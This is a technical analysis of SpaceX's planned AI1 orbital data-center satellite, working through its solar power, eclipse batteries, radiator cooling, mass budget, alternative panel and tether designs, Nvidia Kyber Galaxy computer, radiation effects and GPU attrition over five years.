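At the reported 250 watts per square meter, AI1 would need 600 square meters of solar panels, a little more than two tennis courts, to generate 150 kilowatts. That output implies the panels are 18.4% efficient. An array of that size spread along the whole 70-meter wingspan would be less than 9 meters wide, which fits the published dimensions.

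An efficiency of 18.4% is modest. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (Gaalema, Indyk and Staley, University of Austin, 2026) gives about 20% for thin silicon cells at 25°C, falling to 15.5% at 85°C. AI1's figure is about what such a cell would reach at 45°C. The paper also estimates that the arrays on Starlink V3, SpaceX's next internet satellite, produce 239 watts per square meter. TechSpot reports that AI1 borrows heavily from V3's arrays and cooling system. The gallium arsenide cells on the International Space Station's newer arrays reach about 31%. Using them would shrink AI1's array to about 370 square meters, but they cost several times as much per watt.

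Power is a tighter constraint than area. The array's rating equals the computer's peak demand, which leaves nothing for pumps, lasers, thrusters or electrical losses. AI1 must therefore use a battery during peaks, unless SpaceX's rating leaves out some capacity. At average load, supplying 120 kilowatts to the processors and 5 kilowatts to everything else, through electronics that lose 8%, would take about 136 kilowatts from the array, or 91% of its rating.

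Solar cells also lose output as radiation damages them and as they heat and cool. Slava Turyshev, a physicist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, worked out general sizing rules for these spacecraft in *Orbital Data Centers: Spacecraft Constraints and Economic Viability* (2026). Turyshev assumes that arrays keep between 75% and 95% of their output to the end of their lives, depending on the orbit and how long they serve. An array that starts at 150 kilowatts would end between 112 and 142 kilowatts, and only the upper part of that range supports a steady 120 kilowatts of computing. An array that still produces 150 kilowatts at the end of its life would support that load, but SpaceX has not said whether its 150-kilowatt figure refers to the start or the end.

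Turyshev's reference design, which allows for losses and aging, needs 5,640 square meters of array per megawatt of computing. At that ratio, AI1 would need about 680 square meters for its average load and 850 for its peak. Its 600 square meters is less than both, but not by enough to make the design doubtful.

### Shadow and batteries

AI1 orbits 600 kilometers up, along the line between day and night, but it still passes through the Earth's shadow for part of the year because the Earth's axis is tilted and the orbit itself tilts about 8 degrees from the poles. Around one of the two solstices, these tilts add up, and the plane of the orbit leans about 31 degrees away from facing the Sun squarely. At this altitude, a lean of more than 24 degrees puts part of the orbit in shadow.

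Turyshev's formula gives such an orbit an eclipse season of about three months, during which a satellite spends up to about 21 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in Earth's shadow. Gaalema and his colleagues treat sunlight at 600 and 1,000 kilometers as continuous, which is slightly optimistic, because even at 1,000 kilometers the longest shadow lasts about 13 minutes.

SpaceX could give each satellite enough batteries to keep computing through the shadow. Running at 150 kilowatts for 21 minutes takes about 52 kilowatt-hours. The batteries would have to hold more than that, because draining them completely every time would soon wear them out. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a one-megawatt data center in a much higher orbit, where the longest shadow lasts 69 minutes, would need 9.6 to 19.2 tons of batteries. At the same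 ratio of mass to stored energy, AI1 would need roughly 340 to 690 kilograms, between a sixth and a third of its implied mass.

Pausing the processors whenever AI1 is in shadow would probably be the better choice. The satellite would lose only about 4% of a year's computing and need only a small battery for its controls, heaters and radios. Customers would notice the interruptions unless another satellite took over their requests, but with thousands of satellites in orbit, most would be in sunlight at any moment.

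That solution would not work for the half of SpaceX's example layout at an inclination of 30 degrees, where a satellite spends about a third of each orbit in darkness. To compute continuously, a satellite there would need an array about 60% larger, because the array has to run the processors and charge the battery at the same time. The battery would also go through more than 5,000 cycles a year. AI1 as described suits those orbits only if SpaceX accepts that it will be idle for about a third of the time.

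### How heat gets from a chip into space

AI1 has no air around it to carry heat away, so it can shed heat only as infrared light. *The data center in space is a gamble on five numbers* (Nandlall, 2026) compares an orbital data center to a thousand GPUs sealed inside a thermos flask. A vacuum insulates both, but a thermos also has silvered walls that emit very little infrared, whereas engineers coat a radiator to emit as much as possible.

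In AI1, heat from each chip's transistors passes through the chip's packaging into a cold plate, a metal block with liquid flowing through it. A pump moves the warm liquid to the radiator, where it runs through tubes in a thin panel and warms the surface. The panel emits infrared into space, and the cooler liquid returns to the chips. SpaceX has not named the liquid in these reports. TechSpot considers ammonia more plausible than water. Ammonia stays liquid down to −78°C, while water could freeze in the radiator whenever the processors are idle.

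Heat flows only from warmer to cooler things, so the chip has to be hotter than the liquid, and the liquid hotter than the radiator. This limits the design because a hot radiator can be small, but the chips then have to run even hotter.

Gaalema and his colleagues estimate that the transistors in Nvidia's Rubin GPU run at about 85 to 90°C with coolant at 45°C, the temperature Nvidia specifies. With coolant at 60°C, the transistors reach about 105°C, the limit above which the chip has to slow down. Raising the coolant from 45 to 60°C also increases the energy needed for each token, the small unit of text a model produces, by nearly 30% in their estimate. These numbers are extrapolated from one published operating point, so they are a guide rather than a specification for the Kyber Galaxy computer, which Nvidia is building for Starmind (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

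### What temperature AI1's radiator would reach

The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the heat that a surface emits:

P = ε σ A T⁴

P is the power in watts, A is the emitting area in square meters, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero (0°C is about 273 K). σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is the emissivity, the fraction of a perfect emitter's output that the surface radiates. Good radiator coatings reach about 0.9. Output rises with the fourth power of temperature, so making a radiator 10% hotter in kelvins raises its output by 46%.

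Suppose AI1 has to shed 150 kilowatts. This is about the most it would ever have to shed for long, because its array supplies no more than that. If the 110 square meters is the size of the panel, and both faces emit, the emitting area is 220 square meters:

T⁴ = 150,000 ÷ (0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 220) ≈ 1.34 × 10¹⁰

The fourth root is 340 K, or 67°C. The temperature would be 404 K, or 131°C, if the emitting area were 110 square meters, either because only one face emits or because SpaceX's figure already counts both faces of a smaller panel.

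None of the reports specifies whether the 110 m² counts one side of the radiator or both. Notebookcheck describes "liquid radiators of 110 m²", while Tom's Hardware and TechSpot say "up to" that area. *The Math Behind SpaceX's AI1*, a critical post, describes the radiator as dual-sided but calculates a temperature of about 134°C, which is roughly right for a radiator that emits heat from only one side. Its conclusion that AI1 faces a thermodynamic wall rests partly on that mistake.

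If AI1 is to work with ordinary processors and a 110-square-meter radiator, that figure must describe a panel that emits from both faces. Otherwise the radiator would have to run at 131°C, which is hotter than the chips are allowed to get, so heat could not flow to it without a heat pump that would use a lot of power. Ammonia at 131°C is also within about two degrees of the temperature above which it can no longer exist as a liquid.

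A real radiator also takes in heat. The Earth glows in the infrared, and Gaalema and his colleagues' figures imply that this adds about 34 watts per square meter to a surface at 600 kilometers that faces away from the Sun. Parts of the satellite will also block the radiator's view of space. Turyshev assumes an effective view of 70% to 90%. With the Earth's heat included and a view of 85%, the temperatures rise considerably:

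| Radiator | At 120 kW of heat | At 150 kW of heat |
|---|---|---|
| Both faces, clear view, no outside heat | 48°C | 67°C |
| Both faces, 85% view, heat from Earth | 67°C | 85°C |
| One face, clear view, no outside heat | 109°C | 131°C |

Direct sunlight would be much worse. A white surface that absorbs a fifth of the light would take in about 270 watts per square meter, some 40% of what each face has to shed at full load, and white coatings absorb more as they darken with age. AI1 therefore has to keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun. The day-night orbit makes this fairly easy because the Sun stays on the same side of the satellite, but a loss of pointing would quickly cause a cooling problem.

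The cooling design has little margin. With the coolant and the whole radiator at 60°C, AI1 could shed between 110 and 131 kilowatts, depending on how much of the radiator's view of space is blocked. The average computing load alone is 120 kilowatts. SpaceX could increase the margin with cold plates that bring the coolant closer to the chip's temperature. Gaalema and his colleagues speculate that advanced cooling might cut the temperature difference between chip and radiator to 25°C, which would allow a radiator at 80°C. SpaceX could also treat the 150-kilowatt peak as a short burst, during which the coolant and metal absorb some of the heat, or run the chips more slowly. All three options would be reasonable, but the first needs better hardware than ground data centers normally use, and the other two reduce the computing SpaceX can sell from each satellite.

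### SpaceX's claim and the objections to it

SpaceX claims that cooling in orbit will take a tenth of the power it takes on the ground because the satellites need no chillers, cooling towers or fans. The claim holds up reasonably well. If ammonia warms by 10°C as it passes the chips, about three kilograms must flow past them each second to carry away 150 kilowatts. With a pressure drop of one bar around the loop and a 50% efficient pump, pumping would take about 1.1 kilowatts, less than 1% of the satellite's power. The share is more than ten times as large in a ground data center that uses 10% of its power for cooling.

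But the saving depends on letting the liquid warm up that far. SpaceX might want to halve the temperature rise to keep the chips cooler, which would require twice the flow. In the same pipes, that would create about four times the resistance and raise the pump's power about eightfold, to roughly 9 kilowatts, eliminating most of the saving.

The liquid loop spreads the chips' heat over a radiator much larger than the chips themselves. A Rubin GPU uses 1,800 watts, and at 67°C it needs about 1.3 square meters of two-sided panel. That is large for one chip, but a satellite with a 70-meter wingspan can carry enough panel for a full rack. SpaceWar published the objection that the heat a square meter of radiator can emit is "orders of magnitude too small" for a GPU cluster, which would be true if the radiator were the same size as the chips.

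The comparison with the space station is more serious. Tom's Hardware, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the station's main cooling system sheds about 70 kilowatts through 422 square meters of radiator. AI1 would have to shed eight times as much heat per square meter. The station's ammonia runs only a few degrees above the freezing point of water, and raising the temperature to 67°C would more than double a radiator's output. Heat from the Earth and the Sun also cancels a larger share of what a cold radiator emits. These differences explain much of the gap but probably not all of it, because AI1's radiators would have to perform close to the ideal value in the formula, while the station's perform well below theirs.

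In March, Musk answered critics of the cooling by telling SpaceNews that it was "safe to say SpaceX knows how to do heat rejection in space", and pointed to the Starlink fleet. SpaceX does have that experience, but with satellites that handle much less power. Gaalema and his colleagues estimate that even Starlink V3 has a solar array of about 60 kilowatts. Starlink V3 also sends part of its power away as radio signals, while AI1 would turn nearly all of its power into heat.

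Tony Pan, a technology founder, argued in June in *Why cooling is the real obstacle to space-based data centres* (2026) that cooling may be the largest obstacle the industry has yet to face. He is right that nearly every watt becomes heat, but the calculation above shows that the radiator has to be large, hot and light, not that removing the heat is impossible. AI1's figures look most optimistic on the radiator's mass.

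### Whether 2.1 tons is enough

SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton is equivalent to about 14 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt of computing. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt for a complete spacecraft. An AI1 with a 150-kilowatt computer would weigh between 5 and 9 tons by his figures. Tomaswick (2026), in *The Physics Wall Facing Orbital AI Data Centers*, reported on Turyshev's paper in November as a warning against business plans based on rough calculations.

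The solar array alone could weigh more than the 2.1 tons planned for the whole satellite. Gaalema and his colleagues estimate that Starlink V3's arrays produce about 50 watts per kilogram. At that rate, AI1's array would weigh 3 tons. The best arrays in the survey that Turyshev uses reach 165 watts per kilogram, which would reduce the weight to about 0.9 tons. If AI1 uses V3's solar technology, either SpaceX has made it several times lighter than the estimate or the satellite weighs more than 2.1 tons.

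Radiators vary even more in how much heat they shed per kilogram. At the space station's 13 watts per kilogram, AI1 would need 11.5 tons of radiators to shed 150 kilowatts. At the 170 to 360 watts per kilogram that Forethought considers possible with carbon-fiber panels, it would need only 0.4 to 0.9 tons. Prototype panels have shown the necessary material properties, but Forethought's figures are for passive panels without the pumped liquid that AI1 would use.

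The best array and the best radiator would together weigh about 1.3 tons, leaving 0.8 tons for the computer, frame, battery, thrusters and lasers. The lightest end of every range in Turyshev's paper gives about 15.5 kilograms per kilowatt, assuming no battery for shadows and no power for anything except computing. SpaceX's figure of 70 kilowatts per ton, or about 14.3 kilograms per kilowatt, is still 8% lower. That figure is not physically absurd, but to reach it SpaceX would have to match or beat the best available hardware in every part of the satellite at once. More likely, the figure leaves something out, such as the computer or the propellant.

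A 5-ton satellite would compute just as well but would take up more than twice as much rocket capacity, so the uncertainty about mass affects Starmind's economics much more than its feasibility.

### Two designs that spread the heat out

AI1 keeps its processors together and sends their heat to separate radiators. Two research groups have proposed spreading the processors out instead, so that the heat travels only a short distance.

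Gaalema and his colleagues want to build thin panels, each with solar cells on the front, a radiator on the back and a one-kilowatt computer between them. Each panel would be 1.7 meters square and less than 7 millimeters thick. The back is a vapor chamber, a flat sealed container with a little water inside. The pressure in the chamber is very low, so the water boils at the chip. The vapor spreads out and condenses on the cooler parts of the panel, and a mesh draws the liquid back to the chip without a pump.

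The large radiator keeps the back of the panel at about 35°C and the transistors at about 41°C. In the researchers' comparison, a chip at that temperature uses 0.204 joules per token, against 0.274 for a design with a 60°C radiator, and runs about a quarter faster. The radiator also supports the solar cells, which saves the mass of a separate frame. The panels would weigh 3.15 kilograms per square meter, and a full satellite would provide 112 kilowatts of computing per ton, within the range of 100 to 150 that the researchers describe as SpaceX's goal.

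The arrangement also has drawbacks. The solar cells cannot shed heat through their backs as freely as ordinary ones, so they run at 66°C instead of about 27°C and lose some efficiency. The radiator has to be as large as the array, while a separate two-sided radiator at 60°C needs only a third of that area. Most importantly, the design assumes custom chips, very light solar cells and vapor chambers of a size that nobody has flown. The proposed satellite would have more than 16,000 panels and stretch for 2.2 kilometers, but the panels would also work at a smaller scale. About 150 would match AI1's peak power and weigh 1.4 tons without a hub.

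*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, University of Pennsylvania, 2025) proposes hanging thousands of small computers on a cable. The Earth's gravity pulls harder on the lower end, while the upper end tends to swing outward, so the cable stays taut without a rigid frame. Each computer has two round solar panels 3 meters across, uses about 2 kilowatts and weighs around 10 kilograms. Small pumps push water from the processors to a 2-by-3-meter radiator and keep the electronics at about 80°C.

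That radiator is generous, because if its six square meters shed heat at AI1's rate per square meter, it could cool four such computers. The 10-kilogram total weight looks much less generous, because the solar panels and radiator take up about 7 kilograms, leaving about 3 for the processors, shielding, pumps and communications. The researchers chose an altitude of about 1,600 kilometers because it is roughly the lowest at which this type of orbit avoids the Earth's shadow all year. SpaceX could not use that altitude for Starmind under its present license, which allows orbits only up to 1,002 kilometers.

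| | AI1 | Combined panels | Tethered chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 120 kW average | About 16 MW | 2–20 MW |
| Longest dimension | 70 m | 2.2 km | A few to tens of km |
| How heat moves | Pumped liquid loops | Vapor chamber in each panel | Pumped water in each 2 kW unit |
| Computing per ton | 70 kW | 112 kW | About 200 kW, counting only the units |
| Main altitude studied or planned | 600 km | 1,000 km | 1,600 km |

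AI1 is the most conservative of the three, which is sensible for a first satellite. It resembles spacecraft that SpaceX already builds, and engineers can test its computer, array and radiator separately. Combined panels would be a natural successor if hot chips waste too much power or the pumps prove unreliable.

### Leaks, stopped pumps and stuck panels

A serious disadvantage of a separate radiator is that the satellite depends on liquid flowing outside its body, through joints that unfold and panels that debris or a micrometeoroid could puncture. The chance of a puncture grows with the radiator's area and its time in orbit. Turyshev recommends dividing large radiators into sections with valves, so that a single hole cannot drain the whole system.

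SpaceX has said that AI1 will have redundant pumped loops and shielding. How much the redundancy helps depends on the plumbing. If each loop serves its own panels, losing one would leave half the radiator, enough to shed roughly 55 to 65 kilowatts with coolant at 60°C, and the satellite could keep working at about half its average load. If both loops run through the same panels, the surviving loop could use more of the surface, but a single impact might cut both. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* points out that extra valves, pumps and couplings also add weight and resistance to the flow. The added weight makes the 2.1-ton figure harder to reach.

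A stopped pump is more urgent than a slow leak. If 100 kilograms of ammonia absorbed 150 kilowatts and lost no heat, it would warm by about 18°C a minute. Without flow, the small amount of liquid next to the chips would heat up much faster, and the processors would have to cut their power within seconds. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends software that predicts temperatures and moves or slows work before a chip reaches its limit. This would also help AI1 in normal operation, because the radiator's temperature changes as the satellite orbits the Earth.

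In the eclipse season, AI1 would enter and leave Earth's shadow about 1,400 times a year. If the processors pause each time, the radiator and its joints will cool and warm again, and repeated expansion can loosen seals or crack tubes. Keeping the chips running would reduce these temperature swings, which is a reason to carry the heavier battery.

The array and radiator also have to open correctly the first time, because nobody will be nearby to fix them. If one solar wing stayed folded, the satellite would lose half its electricity. A stuck radiator would be similarly harmful, because the satellite would generate power it couldn't use without overheating. The wings are less of a concern, since SpaceX has unfolded solar arrays on thousands of Starlink satellites. Unfolding liquid-filled radiators is a newer problem for the company, because every hinge needs a hose or rotating joint that stays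 sealed for years.

### What the prototypes would have to measure

The first useful evidence that the power and cooling systems work would be a steady 120 kilowatts at the processors over many orbits, with coolant temperatures that stop rising and chips that do not slow down. SpaceX should report the 150-kilowatt peak separately, along with how long the satellite can hold it. A photograph of an open satellite would show only that it had deployed. A chatbot's answer from orbit would prove even less about cooling, because a computer can run for several minutes while the coolant and metal absorb its heat.

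Engineers can measure the heat that the radiator removes by multiplying the liquid's flow rate by its heat capacity and by the difference in temperature between the radiator's inlet and outlet. If the result matches the electrical power that the satellite uses, the radiator is working as designed. If SpaceX also published the radiator's surface temperature and area, others could check whether both faces emit heat as expected. A surface temperature of 50 to 60°C under the average load would be a good sign, while 80°C would mean that AI1 needs unusually good cold plates or has to run its chips below full speed. Measuring the pump's power consumption would test the claim about cooling overhead.

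Judging the battery and joints will take longer, because a prototype must first pass through a full eclipse season, which comes once a year. A slow fall in coolant pressure over several months, beyond what temperature changes explain, would indicate a leak. SpaceX could also switch off one pump loop to show how much computing the other can support. If the array starts at 150 kilowatts and has to support the average load for five years, it can lose no more than about 2% of its output a year.

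SpaceX can also provide the satellite's weight before launch, measured with its computer installed and its tanks full. At 2.1 tons, the satellite would be lighter than any design Turyshev considers realistic. If it weighed 5 tons, SpaceX would need more than twice the launch capacity its published figure implies.

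## Choosing chips and keeping them working

Each AI1 satellite is to carry one large computer with 72 Nvidia GPUs. Technicians in a data center on the ground can replace a broken part within hours, but nobody will visit a satellite to make repairs. SpaceX therefore needs a computer that can withstand radiation and keep working as its chips fail.

### From any vendor's chips to Nvidia's

SpaceX describes AI1 as "AI chip vendor agnostic". Notebookcheck took this to mean that the satellite could use chips from Nvidia or from Terafab, the chip plant SpaceX is building with Tesla. In June, Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX details its AI1 compute satellite* pointed out that this would let SpaceX buy from whichever company had the best AI chips at the time. In the June video, Musk called Nvidia's Rubin GPU the reference design for the first version, according to coverage reposted by the blogger paserbyp.

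On August 4, SpaceX announced that it would design AI1's computer with Nvidia, using Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that feed work to the GPUs (Arkolith's *SpaceX Puts Nvidia's Rubin Chips Into Orbit*). The same day, Musk told investors on SpaceX's first earnings call that the company would buy GPUs only from Nvidia, both for the ground and for space (HotHardware's *NVIDIA Wins Exclusive SpaceX Pact For Space-Based AI Servers*), because, he said, "they are the best" (Techstrong IT).

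Morningstar's *SpaceX earnings* left open whether this exclusivity was a retreat from plans SpaceX had announced earlier. It at least postpones them. A satellite can have a standard slot for a computer, but another vendor's machine would still need its own cold plates, power supply and months of testing. "Vendor agnostic" is therefore a reasonable description of what later satellites might be, but not a useful description of the first ones.

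Nvidia does not seem to have promised SpaceX exclusivity in return. It offers the new computer to space companies in general, in a full-size class and a much smaller one, and the customer supplies the spacecraft, solar arrays and cooling (Nvidia). Aetherflux, Axiom Space and Starcloud were already working with Nvidia in March, when it announced a smaller space module, according to Via Satellite's *Nvidia Launches New Chips for Space Missions* (2026). SpaceX's rivals can probably buy much the same chips, so its advantage has to come from its satellites and rockets.

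The launch date is less settled than the choice of chips. Musk wrote in late August that Starmind launches would begin in the fourth quarter of 2027 and increase significantly in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads*. SpaceX had earlier planned to fly prototypes early in 2027. Either the schedule has slipped, or the first prototypes will fly without the full Nvidia computer and SpaceX will learn much less from them about the computer's reliability.

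### What Kyber Galaxy is

Nvidia announced the computer, Kyber Galaxy, on December 1. It is a space version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack Nvidia sells to data centers, and has the same 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. Nvidia (2026) says it designed the machine with SpaceX and intends it as a reference architecture for other companies' orbital computers.

The 72 GPUs work as one system because large AI models do not fit on a single chip. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, and a large model's parameters can fill the memory of several GPUs. Those GPUs must exchange intermediate results for every token the model produces. Nvidia's NVLink connections carry this traffic inside the box, so a satellite can run a large model without depending on slower links to its neighbors.

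On the ground, a spine of cables connects the GPUs. Kyber Galaxy replaces it with a midplane, a rigid circuit board into which 18 compute blades and nine switch blades plug directly, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026). This saves space and removes cables that could shake loose during launch. But every GPU then depends on the midplane, which nobody can replace in orbit.

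*Nvidia and SpaceX Will Put Vera Rubin AI Supercomputers in Orbit* (Faisal, 2026) gives the computer's weight as roughly half a metric ton and reports that its materials release little gas in a vacuum, where escaping vapors can settle on lenses and other sensitive surfaces. Nvidia's targets for the computer are a third of the ground rack's size and weight, though headlines present them as already met. Those targets don't cover the rest of the satellite. Half a ton is a large part of the 2.1 tons that SpaceX's published figures imply for the whole satellite. With the lightest solar array and radiator in the published estimates, only about 300 kilograms would remain for the frame, battery, thrusters and lasers.

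### Whether AI1 can run it at full speed

SpaceX first sized AI1 for a computer that draws less power than Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack. In June, Musk compared AI1's power to that of one rack of Nvidia's previous generation, the GB300, which draws about 140 kilowatts and fits within AI1's 150-kilowatt peak. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo estimates that a Vera Rubin rack draws about 190 kilowatts in an efficient mode and 230 in its fastest one. Even at 1,800 watts each, its 72 GPUs would take 130 kilowatts, leaving 20 of AI1's 150 for the CPUs, switches and electrical losses.

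Basenor reports that Musk responded on July 16 by raising the satellite's peak power to about 250 kilowatts, with help from a battery, and its average to about 160. Musk said that GPUs doing inference around the clock use about two-thirds of their peak power on average. The new figures would suit a Vera Rubin rack well, but SpaceX's page still lists a peak of 150 kilowatts and an average of 120. A 160-kilowatt average would require more cooling and a larger solar array than the one reported in June.

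The performance figure does not show which version SpaceX will build. Nvidia (2026) promises up to 3.6 exaflops per satellite, or 3.6 billion billion calculations a second, in NVFP4, a format that stores each number in four bits. A single Rubin GPU reaches 50 petaflops in that format, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), so 72 of them would reach exactly 3.6 exaflops. The figure is therefore the theoretical maximum for 72 chips and does not account for a satellite's limited power.

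To estimate that deduction roughly, suppose full speed takes 230 kilowatts and AI1 supplies 150, or 65% of that. If speed fell in proportion to power, the satellite would reach 2.3 exaflops. Chips usually do better, because engineers can lower the voltage along with the clock speed, and power then falls roughly with the cube of speed. In that ideal case, the satellite would keep 87% of its speed, or 3.1 exaflops. At the 120-kilowatt average, the same two assumptions give 1.9 and 2.9 exaflops.

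AI1 could therefore carry the Vera Rubin computer even with its original power supply, though the computer would run moderately slower. The slowdown might be smaller for a chatbot, because the GPUs spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. Customers would pay for sustained performance, but GeekRadar notes that Nvidia has published no sustained result for an operating satellite.

### SpaceX's own chips

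SpaceX wants to make chips as well as buy them. The Terafab project is to manufacture them in the United States, according to the Miami Herald, and Notebookcheck reports that it will use a 2-nanometer process, among the most advanced in the industry. When Musk presented the project in March, he said that one of its chips would be designed for space and run hotter than usual, so that satellites could have smaller radiators. But chips waste more power when they run hot, so the satellites would also need larger solar arrays.

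The main reason to build a plant is the number of chips needed. According to Techstrong IT, SpaceX wrote in its May stock filing that it eventually wants to launch 100 gigawatts of computing a year. At 120 kilowatts and 72 GPUs per satellite, that would take about 60 million GPUs a year. Nvidia would have to reserve an enormous share of its output for one customer, and it depends on other companies' factories. New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure* reports that Musk expects a "very significant percentage" of Nvidia's GPUs in 2027, but SpaceX also needs those for its data centers on the ground.

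Fanatical Futurist's *SpaceX reveals its first orbital data center AI1* (2026) points out that SpaceX cannot yet guarantee its own chip supply. Advanced chip plants usually take years to build and longer to produce a high share of working chips, and neither SpaceX nor Tesla has run one. Terafab is therefore unlikely to matter for the satellites of 2027 and 2028, though Starmind's chances of ever approaching a million satellites depend heavily on it.

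### How radiation harms a chip

The Earth's magnetic field deflects many of the charged particles from the Sun and deep space, and traps others in belts around the planet. At 600 kilometers, AI1 would fly below most of the trapped radiation, but it would still cross the South Atlantic Anomaly, where the inner belt dips closest to the Earth. Its near-polar orbit would also take it through regions where the field gives less protection.

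Some of the damage builds up slowly. Particles passing through a chip leave electric charge in its insulating layers, which makes transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads, a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram. A chip works normally up to some dose and then begins to malfunction.

A single-event upset occurs when one energetic particle strikes a chip and flips a bit, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. It usually leaves no lasting damage. Most flips do little harm to an AI model, because one slightly wrong number among hundreds of billions rarely changes an answer. But a flip in the wrong place can make one number enormous and corrupt every answer until the computer reloads the model, or it can freeze the processor. A particle can also trigger a latch-up, a short circuit inside the chip that may destroy it unless the power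 goes off quickly.

**Shielding** stops electrons and slow protons, but the fastest particles pass through any thickness a satellite could reasonably carry. A centimeter of aluminum around a box the size of Kyber Galaxy, roughly half a cubic meter, would weigh about 100 kilograms, a fifth of the computer's weight. SpaceX therefore has a strong reason to use no more shielding than the chips need.

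**Error correction** stores extra check bits with the data. The usual scheme repairs one flipped bit in a block and detects two. It protects memory well but covers less of the circuitry that does the calculations. Another method, lockstep processing, runs the same calculation on two chips and compares the results. SiliconANGLE suggested that Nvidia's March module might use lockstep, because a picture seemed to show two chips. Using it across all of Kyber Galaxy would halve the useful computing, so SpaceX will probably reserve it for the small computers that steer the satellite.

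**Restarts and spares** handle the remaining faults. Software can reload a corrupted model, reset a frozen GPU or move its work to another. Faisal reports that Kyber Galaxy is radiation-tolerant and can recover from single-event upsets. But "radiation-tolerant" has no fixed threshold, so a buyer would want to know the dose at which the chips start to fail and how often they need a restart before then.

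### What the tests have found

The most relevant test comes from Google, which has its own plan to put AI computers in orbit. *Towards a Future Space-Based, Highly Scalable AI Infrastructure System Design* (2025) reports that Google exposed a working Trillium TPU, one of its AI chips, to a beam of 67-megaelectronvolt protons. Google expected a shielded chip to receive about 750 rads over five years in a sun-synchronous orbit. The high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor, was the most sensitive part and began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads. No chip failed permanently from the accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rads, the highest level tested.

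This is good news for AI1 at 600 kilometers, since the memory had a margin of almost three and the rest of the chip had much more. But SpaceX's license extends to 1,002 kilometers, and half of the satellites in its example layout would fly near that limit, where there is several times as much trapped radiation. Those satellites would have less margin and might need thicker shielding or have to be retired sooner.

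Google's researchers thought the rate of sudden errors was probably acceptable for inference but said training needed more study. An error during inference spoils one answer or a few, while an error during training can spread to thousands of chips because they work in step. SpaceX's emphasis on inference therefore makes sense because of radiation as well as communication.

The result applies only partly to Nvidia's chips. A Rubin GPU has nine times as much high-bandwidth memory as a Trillium TPU, so it would have about nine times as many memory errors if each bit were equally sensitive. A proton beam also cannot reproduce the heavy ions in cosmic rays, which are rarer than protons but more likely to cause a latch-up. SpaceX and Nvidia would need to test Rubin chips with both protons and heavy ions.

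NASA has tested commercial GPUs for years, mostly small ones. In April 2017, Edward Wyrwas of its Goddard Space Flight Center took an inexpensive Nvidia GTX 1050 to the proton therapy center at Massachusetts General Hospital and exposed it to 200-megaelectronvolt protons for a first measure of its susceptibility to radiation. In such tests, a processor typically freezes and needs a restart long before the dose does lasting harm. The results help in choosing defenses, but results from a 75-watt graphics card don't reliably predict how often a Rubin GPU will freeze.

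Starcloud went further by flying a data center chip. Its first satellite, of about 60 kilograms, reached orbit in November 2025 with an Nvidia H100, then one of the most common GPUs for AI. Starcloud used the chip to run Google's Gemma language model and to train a very small model on the works of Shakespeare. The flight showed that such a chip can survive launch and do AI work in orbit.

Starcloud's mission showed less about whether chips can last for years in orbit. It carried one H100 GPU, was planned for less than a year, and was exposed to less radiation because it flew well below AI1's altitude. Kyber Galaxy has 72 GPUs that each use more than twice the H100's power and have to communicate constantly. Other parts can also fail before the processors. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's first Spaceborne Computer, an ordinary server that ran on the International Space Station from 2017 to 2019,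 lost nine of its 20 solid-state drives. AI1 will need some solid-state storage to hold spare copies of its models.

### Five years without a repair

GPUs break even without radiation. One of the best records of these failures is in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which describes training a model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, faulty GPUs interrupted training 148 times and faulty GPU memory another 72 times. Those 220 failures amount to 1.3% of the GPUs, or about 9% a year.

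If a satellite loses 9% of its working GPUs each year, the number left after five years is:

72 × 0.91⁵ ≈ 45

After five years, 62% of the chips would still work. The first failure would come after about eight weeks on average. Since most of the losses would come later, the satellite would average 57 working GPUs over the five years, or 80% of what it launched with.

Meta's rate probably overstates permanent failures, because a reset can revive some of the GPUs that stop a training run. It also comes from new machines, which tend to have more defects. SpaceX could run each computer at full power for several weeks before launch and replace whatever fails. Engineers could also use the version planned for data centers on the ground to find the design's weak points before thousands of copies are in orbit. But Meta's GPUs did not endure a launch, radiation or repeated heating and cooling.

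How the failures are contained may matter more than the rate. Each of Kyber Galaxy's 18 compute blades holds four GPUs. If one bad GPU disables its whole blade, the losses multiply:

| GPUs failing per year | Working after five years, if each fails alone | Working after five years, if each takes its blade with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68 | 59 |
| 3% | 62 | 39 |
| 9% | 45 | 11 |

At 9% a year, the satellite would still be quite productive in the middle column but nearly useless in the last. Nvidia therefore has to make sure that software can switch off a single GPU and leave its neighbors running. The table also leaves out the parts that all 72 GPUs share, such as the midplane and the main power supply, where a failure would end the satellite's computing at once.

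Software also has to handle numbers of GPUs that don't match how models are split. Engineers often split a large model across 64 chips, which would leave AI1 with eight spares. If 9% of the GPUs failed each year, the spares would run out after about 15 months. The satellite could still do useful work after that by switching to smaller models that need 32 or 16 GPUs each.

As chips fail, the remaining ones can use the power the others no longer need. The satellite's computing would therefore fall more slowly than its number of working GPUs, at least until its solar array weakened too. If a full rack of 72 GPUs needs 230 kilowatts, AI1 would have to slow them all down, even at its original peak power. At that peak, it could run 45 GPUs at full speed, which would need about 144 kilowatts.

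### Whether the chips become obsolete first

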